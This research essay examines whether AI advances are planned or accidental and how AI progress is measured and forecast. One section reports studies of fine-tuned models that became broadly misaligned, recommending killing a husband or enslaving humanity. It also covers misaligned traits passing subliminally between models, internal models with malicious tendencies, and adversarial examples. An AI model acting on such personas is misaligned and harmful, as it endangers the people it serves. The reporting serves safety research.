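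Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than a normal distribution implies. They saw some clear breaks in the trends, but these were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. This is compatible with the jumps that AI Impacts found, because a single bridge can break the record for span, while the cost of a chemical usually falls only as a whole industry changes. AI Impacts also searched for jumps, while Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data they could get. Farmer and Lafond's sample is biased too, because it leaves out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster who doesn't know in advance whether a technology will keep improving should expect larger errors than theirs.

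Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement, plus a small constant. A fast trend is therefore harder to forecast in absolute terms, but the forecast errors are not necessarily larger when measured in years of progress.

Adding production data does not seem to remove the errors. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units ever made instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Wright's law with simple extrapolation over time and finds that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

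A forecaster who bases error bars on Farmer and Lafond's 53 cost records needs to allow separately only for jumps that such records would rarely contain, like those of the *Great Eastern* or YBCO.

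## Planned and unplanned advances in the history of AI

No one appears to have counted accidental advances in AI the way Campanario and Krauss counted them in science. The closest work, *Modelling serendipity in a computational context* (2014), is about designing computer systems that can notice and use chance events. The survey by Nagaoka and colleagues included computer science, but it covered answers to unposed questions rather than accidents, and the papers it surveyed predate modern AI.

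Individual cases are better documented. For each of the twelve well-known advances below, we know roughly what the researchers wanted, what surprised them and whether outsiders expected the advance. Some made AI systems more capable, while others mainly changed how people understood or used them.

### Advances that someone was aiming for

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that was a few years ahead of its trend in 2012, was a planned advance. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then a graduate student in Toronto, believed neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky already had code for running neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs). He spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer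 in his bedroom at his parents' house.

Although AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was planned, its success surprised most of the field. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, neural networks had gone out of fashion, and the 2011 ImageNet winner had barely improved on the 2010 winner. Fei-Fei Li was not thinking about neural networks when she started ImageNet. Nor was Jensen Huang of Nvidia when he launched CUDA, the software that lets GPUs do work other than graphics. He hoped scientists would use it for tasks like weather simulation. AlexNet depended on both projects, though each was started for another purpose.

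There were earlier signs that a result like AlexNet's was coming. DanNet, a Swiss laboratory's network that also used GPUs, had won four smaller image contests in 2011. AlexNet's design was close to the one Yann LeCun had used in the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 60,000. If Krizhevsky had turned Sutskever down, someone else would probably have got a similar result within a few years.

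The Transformer is the network design behind most large language models. Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues, most of them at Google, developed it to make translation systems faster to train. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of GPUs, while the Transformer compares all the words with each other at once. In 2017 it set a record for a single model in English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The inventors expected it to have other uses and planned to try it on images, audio and video next. Their paper did not mention chatbots or protein structures, but the design became important for both. The advance was planned but these uses were not, and a forecaster who saw only a better translation system would have missed most of its importance.

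The next two advances came from deliberate tests of scale. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as the model gets more parameters, data and computation. They had set out to measure this relationship, and the surprise was how regular the curves were. A team at Baidu had found similar curves in 2017. Later in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large model could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, had already done some tasks without specific training for them, and the GPT-3 team wanted to know whether a model over 100 times larger would do better.

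Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They gave a model eight examples with the working written out, and its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. Other researchers had already trained models to write out intermediate steps, but Wei's team found that large models could do this without extra training, while small ones gained little or nothing. A model can therefore have a useful ability for some time before anyone finds the prompt that brings it out.

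OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. During training, an early version of R1 improved from 16 to 71 per cent on a difficult maths competition. It also began to go back and correct its own working, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Other researchers later found some of the same behaviour in the model before this training, so the self-correction was less surprising than it seemed. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, published their methods about four months after OpenAI first released o1. This suggests that OpenAI was not far ahead, although the discovery was not fully independent because both companies already knew that the approach worked.

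ChatGPT increased the use of language models more than it advanced their capabilities. When OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a research preview to collect feedback, developers had already had access to similar models for months. It gained a million users in five days. The release was planned, but its popularity surprised OpenAI's staff.

An advance can be planned even if researchers did not know beforehand what would work. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) attributes the rapid progress since about 2012 more to trial and error than to theory, and adds that many of GPT-4's abilities surprised the people who made it. But if someone tries fifty changes to improve a model and one works, they have found what they were looking for, even if nobody can explain why it works.

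### Surprises found by looking inside

In 2017 three OpenAI researchers wanted a network to learn about sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) without labelled examples. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes how they trained it for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to its 4,096 internal units, using a method that favours solutions with few units.

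In the work described in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a classifier used surprisingly few of the model's 4,096 units. When the researchers investigated, they found that a single unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. That unit alone classified 92.3 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for all the units together. "We were very surprised that our model learned an interpretable feature," the team wrote.

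In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI were looking for a representation of sentiment in a language model, and they found one. Only its form, a single unit, was unexpected, and even that had precedents, since Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had found units that tracked quotation marks and line length in 2015. The result also encouraged OpenAI to train larger models to predict text, and Radford was the first author of the original GPT paper a year later.

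The discovery of adversarial examples was closer to an accident. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, wanted to see what image-recognition networks respond to, so he changed pictures step by step until the network assigned them to a different class. His co-author Ian Goodfellow later said that Szegedy had expected the pictures to start looking like the new class. Instead, the network's classification changed while the pictures looked the same to a person. Szegedy and his colleagues published the finding in 2013. Security researchers had been fooling spam filters and other simple classifiers for about a decade, so the general problem was known, but few people expected it in networks that recognised images so well.

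### Grokking and the forgotten training run

Researchers discovered grokking because someone forgot to turn off an experiment. A team at OpenAI was studying how small networks learn arithmetic. According to MIT Technology Review, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needed before it could add any two numbers. The models memorised the sums they were trained on but failed on new ones. Researchers usually stop training at this point, because further training tends to worsen results on new data.

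Accounts of what happened next differ. Alethea Power, the team's leader, told a conference in 2022 that a colleague had gone on vacation without stopping a run. Automatic tests then alerted the rest of the team that the network had become accurate on sums it had never seen. She said that by "lucky" she meant "forgetful," as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024). In MIT Technology Review's version, Burda and Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found the result when they came back. In both versions, nobody had meant to train the network for so long.

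In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) measured the delay using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, here one with 97 numbers. In their main example, a network learned division from half of all the possible problems. It got almost all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. The main text does not mention the forgotten run and presents the work as a study of how networks generalise from small datasets. Anyone counting accidents from papers alone would have classed grokking as planned, which is the problem Ross and colleagues describe.

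In Yaqub's scheme, grokking's type depends on how one describes the team's goal. If they wanted a network that could add, they found what they were looking for by accident, and grokking is Mertonian, like Goodyear's rubber. If they wanted to know how many examples a network needs, the delay was an answer to a different question, and grokking is Walpolian. The second description fits better because the paper became famous for the delay.

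Other researchers had already seen something similar. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported double descent, in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model gets larger. Others soon found that the same pattern could appear with longer training. Power and colleagues cite this work, but the effect they found was far more extreme. Their experiments needed only one GPU, so another group could easily have made the same discovery once it had a reason to keep training a network that seemed to have failed.

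The later explanation made grokking look less abrupt. Neel Nanda analysed a similar network and found that it added numbers by converting them into sines and cosines. The network built this general method gradually while still relying on memorised answers, and its test accuracy jumped only near the end. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed how to control the effect, producing it in tasks with images, language and molecules and removing it from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reported grokking in simpler statistical methods too, including linear regression.

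Grokking was useful because it gave researchers a small, repeatable case in which they could watch a network move from memorising to generalising, but it did not directly make AI systems more capable. The original network had about 400,000 parameters and did sums that a short program could do perfectly. As of 2024, researchers had studied grokking only in very small networks.

### Emergent misalignment

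Emergent misalignment is the name for what happens when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Jan Betley, one of the discoverers, called it "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The steps that led to it are unusually well recorded:

1. Betley's group at the nonprofit Truthful AI was studying whether models can describe their own habits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small dataset, to prefer gambles to safe payments. When asked, the model described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data never mentioned risk.
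2. They repeated the test with 6,000 examples of computer code that contained security flaws. No label marked the code as unsafe. The resulting model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100.
3. They also asked it how well aligned it was with human values, and it answered 40 out of 100. Since these models had described themselves accurately so far, the researchers decided to check whether this one really was misaligned.
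4. Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. It refused.
5. The researchers then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Some of the answers recommended taking expired medicine, killing a husband or enslaving humanity.

Every question in this sequence was deliberate, and nobody made a mistake. The accident was that a side question got an odd answer, which led to a finding the team was not looking for. It meets the definition of an accidental discovery and is a clear Walpolian case. Chance had a smaller role than in grokking, because a team that routinely asks its models many questions will eventually get a strange answer. The team showed skill in taking the score of 40 seriously and in continuing after the napalm test suggested that nothing was wrong.

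The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Secure code did not produce misalignment, and insecure code mostly did not either when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore depended on the code being both insecure and unrequested.

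The evidence of surprise is better here than for most discoveries because the team collected it before publishing. They gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, wrote in a post quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Evans could cite the survey when a commenter said the result was to be expected. He has since called it "a little survey", so it doesn't show exactly how rare correct predictions were. thezvi considers one earlier paper a possible forerunner. That paper found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses requests, which falls well short of predicting that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise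 Hitler.

Other groups soon extended the finding. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical and financial advice and got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI linked the effect to a "misaligned persona" learned from the model's original training data, and found that further fine-tuning could reverse it. By June 2026, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answers to different questions would be (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

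### Subliminal learning and the cases of 2026

Truthful AI was also involved in the discovery of subliminal learning in 2025. Researchers took a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it favoured owls about 60 per cent of the time. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same original model.

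Neither the magazine nor Evans explains how the team came to try this, so the role of chance is unknown. There was a distant precedent in 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed that a student network could learn to recognise a handwritten digit missing from its training examples, using only the teacher's detailed scores for other digits.

The cause of subliminal learning is still disputed. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering left meaningful clues in the data. Alex Cloud, one of the discoverers, replies that even the model that generated the numbers cannot identify which ones are associated with a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. That would make the effect much less general than it first seemed. But the original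 study also found it in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, which would be harder to explain this way.

Owain Evans described several newer cases in a 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The clearest accident happened when his group was trying to understand some odd results and fine-tuned a model on about 200 outdated bird names. The model began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it might name the electric telegraph when asked for a recent invention. "We discovered this by accident," Evans said, adding that it does not happen with every model.

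Another case came to light in 2026 at Anthropic. The company had trained some models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure how dangerous they might be. These models also had some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended or noticed. This was an accident in ordinary development work, but a foreseeable one, since the paper on emergent misalignment had been out for over a year. The case also suggests that if Betley's group had ignored the score of 40, someone else would probably have found the effect soon. But the people who found it in Anthropic's models may have looked only because of the earlier paper.

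Google DeepMind found that one Gemini model's tendency to deny that the year was 2026 had transferred to another Gemini model, even though the developers had filtered out examples of it. Evans considers this related to subliminal learning but different from it, because the company had trained the two models separately.

### The cases compared

In this table, "accidental" has its strict sense. The last two rows are the newer cases and are not among the original twelve.

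| Advance | Goal | What was unexpected | Foreseen by outsiders? | Main change | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Recognise photographs with a large neural network | Its lead over other methods | By a few | Capability | Planned |
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | See what image networks respond to | Invisible changes fooled them | Partly, from work on spam filters | Understanding | Accidental (odd observation) |
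| Transformer, 2017 | Faster training for translation | The range of later uses | Partly, by its inventors | Capability | Planned, with unplanned uses |
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | Learn sentiment from unlabelled text | One unit did nearly all the work | Partly | Understanding | Planned |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Measure the effect of size, data and computation | How regular the curves were | Yes, by a team at Baidu | Understanding | Planned |
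| GPT-3, 2020 | Test learning from prompts at a larger scale | How well it worked | Partly, from GPT-2 | Capability | Planned |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Improve reasoning | Large models needed no extra training | Partly | Capability | Planned |
| Grokking, 2022 | Study how networks learn arithmetic | Success long after memorising | Partly, from double descent | Understanding | Accidental (forgotten run) |
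| ChatGPT, 2022 | Collect feedback on a chatbot | Its popularity | By few | Use | Planned, with an unplanned reception |
| o1 and R1, 2024–25 | Train models to reason | Self-correction during training | Largely | Capability | Planned |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Test whether models can describe their habits | Insecure code led to general malice | No, according to a small survey | Understanding | Accidental (odd observation) |
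| Subliminal learning, 2025 | Not known | Traits passed through unrelated numbers | Barely | Understanding | Unknown |
| Nineteenth-century persona | Explain odd results in language models | Bird names changed the whole persona | Partly, from emergent misalignment | Understanding | Accidental (odd observation) |
| Misaligned internal models, 2026 | Measure dangerous abilities | The models had malicious tendencies | Partly, from emergent misalignment | Understanding | Accidental (side effect of training) |

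All the accidents in the table changed what researchers understood, while the advances that mainly raised capability were planned. This difference may be real, because making a model more capable usually takes a lot of computation that someone has to decide to pay for, whereas anyone who asks a finished model questions can come across odd behaviour. But it could also come from how people report their work. If a mistyped setting made a model better, the paper would probably just list the new setting.

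### What a real base rate would need

Three of the original twelve advances (25 per cent) were accidental, or one in twelve (8 per cent) if only mishaps such as the forgotten run count. These figures are very weak evidence, even though they match the range from the histories of science, because they depend on which advances are listed. Grokking and emergent misalignment were included partly because their origins make good stories. A list of the twelve methods that contributed most to today's models would probably omit both, as well as adversarial examples, and might contain no accidental advances, whereas well over half of a list of strange discoveries about language models could be accidental.

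The twelve cases on the list would be too few to estimate the share of accidental advances even if they were a random sample. Three of them were accidents, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 57 per cent. If the true share were around 15 per cent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take about 200 cases.

A yearly rate is slightly easier to bound. The list contains three accidental discoveries between 2013 and 2025, or about one every four years. This is a minimum for discoveries this well known, since a fuller search could only add to the count. It covers only changes in understanding, so it gives no rate for accidents that raise capability, which are the ones that could cause capability to depart from its trend.

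To get a proper base rate, researchers would have to choose cases without knowing how they began. They could draw at random from the most cited machine-learning papers of each year, or list every method used in a leading open model and trace each one to its origin. The two samples would measure different things, because the first would include many findings about how models behave and the second only methods that improved a model. At least two people should classify each case independently, using a definition fixed in advance.

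Accidental advances are easier to trace in AI research than in older sciences because training runs leave dated logs, and code repositories record each change and often the reason for it. Researchers could use these records to check what a team intended without relying on anyone's memory. The records would also include forgotten runs and odd results that led nowhere, which histories of discovery leave out. The companies that train the largest models keep most of these records private, so a count of accidental advances would probably have to start with universities and open projects.

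## Trends and sudden gains in measured AI progress

An important advance should show up in tests of the finished models, even if the company behind it keeps its records private. Researchers track AI progress through training computation, errors in predicting text, scores on standard tests, and the length of the tasks models can finish. Progress on these measures sped up at different times, so which advances look sudden depends partly on the measure chosen.

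### Training computation and pretraining loss

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it has grown 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Computation is an input, and a model's abilities don't always track it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its older GPT-4.5. According to the research group Epoch AI, companies had been rapidly expanding the later stages of training, but could not continue for much more than a year without increasing total computation again.

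Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

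Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. By November the new line was roughly 4.6 years ahead of the old one. The change of slope is large, but the lead built up over several models and falls well short of a ten-year discontinuity.

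Part of the change may come from the test itself. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and recent models train more on code than older ones did. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, but *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, expresses doubt about that explanation.

Loss also misses whatever happens after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic, which scored OpenAI's models on its own capability index:

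| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 index points per year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the improvement did not show up in the loss.

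### A speed-up in combined test scores

A single benchmark, or standard test, stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and it equals one half when C = D. They then found the values that best fitted 1,324 known scores. Release dates and training computation played no part in the fit, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise steadily.

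The best models improved fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change of slope, the change came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that progress sped up by 90 per cent at the same date. It links the speed-up to the rise of reasoning models, although the first of them, a preview of o1, came out five months later.

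On simulated data with no change of slope, the test for a speed-up still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. But growth in METR's measure of task length also sped up in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely here.

Epoch's scores can also be checked for the kind of jump AI Impacts looked for. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, the best score rose by about 6.2 points a year. In December 2024, o1 scored 10 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.6 years. It took just under seven months, so reasoning models put the index about one year ahead of its trend. The index then grew faster than it had before o1, which mattered more than the jump itself.

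The 2024 speed-up came mostly from OpenAI's models. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. One new method that reached the two companies at different times could explain both changes.

AP (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because the company probably also gave its researchers much more computation for experiments. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic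 in October 2026*, 2026).

### The length of tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents on more than a hundred software tasks. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

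The summary page *METR Benchmarking* reports that the longest horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days). That is sevenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the older trend of doubling every seven months. At the current rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would require the horizon to grow more than 300-million-fold at once, so a change of slope is a more useful sign of a breakthrough.

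The recent part of the trend is uncertain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it has published no horizon estimates for several 2026 models, including GPT-5.5. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes as illegitimate. It is therefore hard to tell whether the fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 brought a matching rise in the length of tasks its models can complete.

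### How much better methods contribute

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate it as the improvement that extra computation does not explain. Ho and colleagues used the equation

C = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

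The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range is 1 to 50.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods account for 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year, slightly more than half, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units is wide enough to include both a minor and a dominant role. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this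 total includes reinforcement learning.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

In a 2013 review, Grace examined chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, and found that progress in most of these areas came in many small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Hernandez and Brown (2020) quote the review in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

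Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to find out which methods were responsible:

1. They took a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the network during training. They measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two.
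2. They combined the improvements and compared the result with an LSTM, the type of network that came before the Transformer. The total saving was 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate savings had predicted 21.7-fold.
3. They trained both types of network at several sizes. When they set a more demanding target for the loss, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The newer components showed no such growth.
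4. They extended these curves to the amount of computation typical of 2023 and added published estimates for methods they had not tested.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

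The shares are logarithmic because the savings multiply. The second row is DeepMind researchers' 2022 correction to the advice from the 2020 scaling laws. Two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

A single discovery can produce a smooth trend if its benefit grows with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to F^(−r) for the old design and F^(−s) for the new one, where F is computation and s is larger than r. The saving from the new design then grows in proportion to F^(1 − r/s). If r/s were 0.75, the saving would grow with the fourth root of computation. With computation rising 4.1-fold a year, measured efficiency would improve by 42 per cent a year without any further discoveries.

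Measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with one later improvement, mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The extrapolation is the weakest step, because the largest network in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and the 352-fold saving applies to models trained with far more computation. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The two large changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the gap between the two curves by 25 per cent. However, the researchers did not test improvements in training data, and their analysis stops in 2023. They cite a separate estimate that the later move to reasoning models was equivalent to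 about ten times more pretraining computation.

The reason the largest gains depended on scale is also unclear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. With fixed computation, they might have found other methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) adds that AI companies probably compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. Computation grows little in that time, so scale would barely inflate their estimates.

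Concentrated gains show that a steady efficiency trend can depend on very few discoveries. They are not evidence that those discoveries were accidental, since the Transformer came from a planned project. Such discoveries are easy to underrate at first, because small-scale tests show only a small part of their eventual benefit.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined emergent abilities as those that small language models lack and larger ones have. Wei and his colleagues plotted test scores against training computation and found many tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, for example, could barely do three-digit addition. If such jumps were real, nobody could forecast these abilities by studying smaller models.

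Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the scoring method had created many of the jumps. An arithmetic answer usually counts as wrong unless every digit is right, so a model may get more digits right for a long time without its score changing. When the researchers gave partial credit, GPT-3's sudden rise became gradual. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

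A task of ten steps shows how this works. If a model must get every step right and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the chance per step to the power of ten:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's success rate on each step of a multi-step task rises from 50 to 70 per cent, a user would notice almost no difference, but a rise from 80 to 99 per cent turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. The scoring method creates the sharp rise, but the rise is real for anyone who needs the whole task done. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress. For forecasting, it matters whether success on the individual steps can be measured before models start to complete the whole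 task.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, gives another reason to distrust an apparent jump. As models received extra training on the kind of task in the test, the sudden gains gradually disappeared. Some small models had apparently lacked practice with the task rather than the capacity to do it.

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either succeeded or failed almost completely, and the share of successful runs rose smoothly with network size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sharp jump or a gradual rise in performance, depending on chance.

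The ten-step model doesn't fully explain METR's results. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on the number of independent steps, it should have succeeded about half the time on each of these tasks. The tasks differ in which skills they need as well as in length.

### What a smooth total can hide

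An average score can rise steadily even if each skill in it improves suddenly. Suppose an index averages scores on 20 skills, and each month one of them goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The index rises by 5 points a month, and a forecaster could predict the index perfectly without knowing which skill would improve next.

Real indices hide smaller differences of the same kind. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, because AI abilities are uneven compared with people's.

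The size of a jump depends on the scale used to measure it. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark takes about the same gain in capability as a rise from 95 to 98 per cent. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a large jump on one measure can be a small one on another.

Loss has the same weakness when used to predict particular skills. A commenter in the forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* argued that no one could have predicted GPT-3's new abilities from its loss. In November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said in response to OpenAI's figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative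 capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

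## The track record of AI forecasts

Anyone can fit a trend to past scores, so predictions recorded before the outcome are a better test of forecasting. Several groups have collected such predictions about AI since 2022. When AI advances faster than predicted, an unforeseen method may have pushed progress above its trend, or the trend may have continued when forecasters expected it to slow. Only the first case gives forecasters a reason to add an allowance for surprise discoveries.

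### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament about existential risk that the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had thought the results on AI unlikely:

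| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
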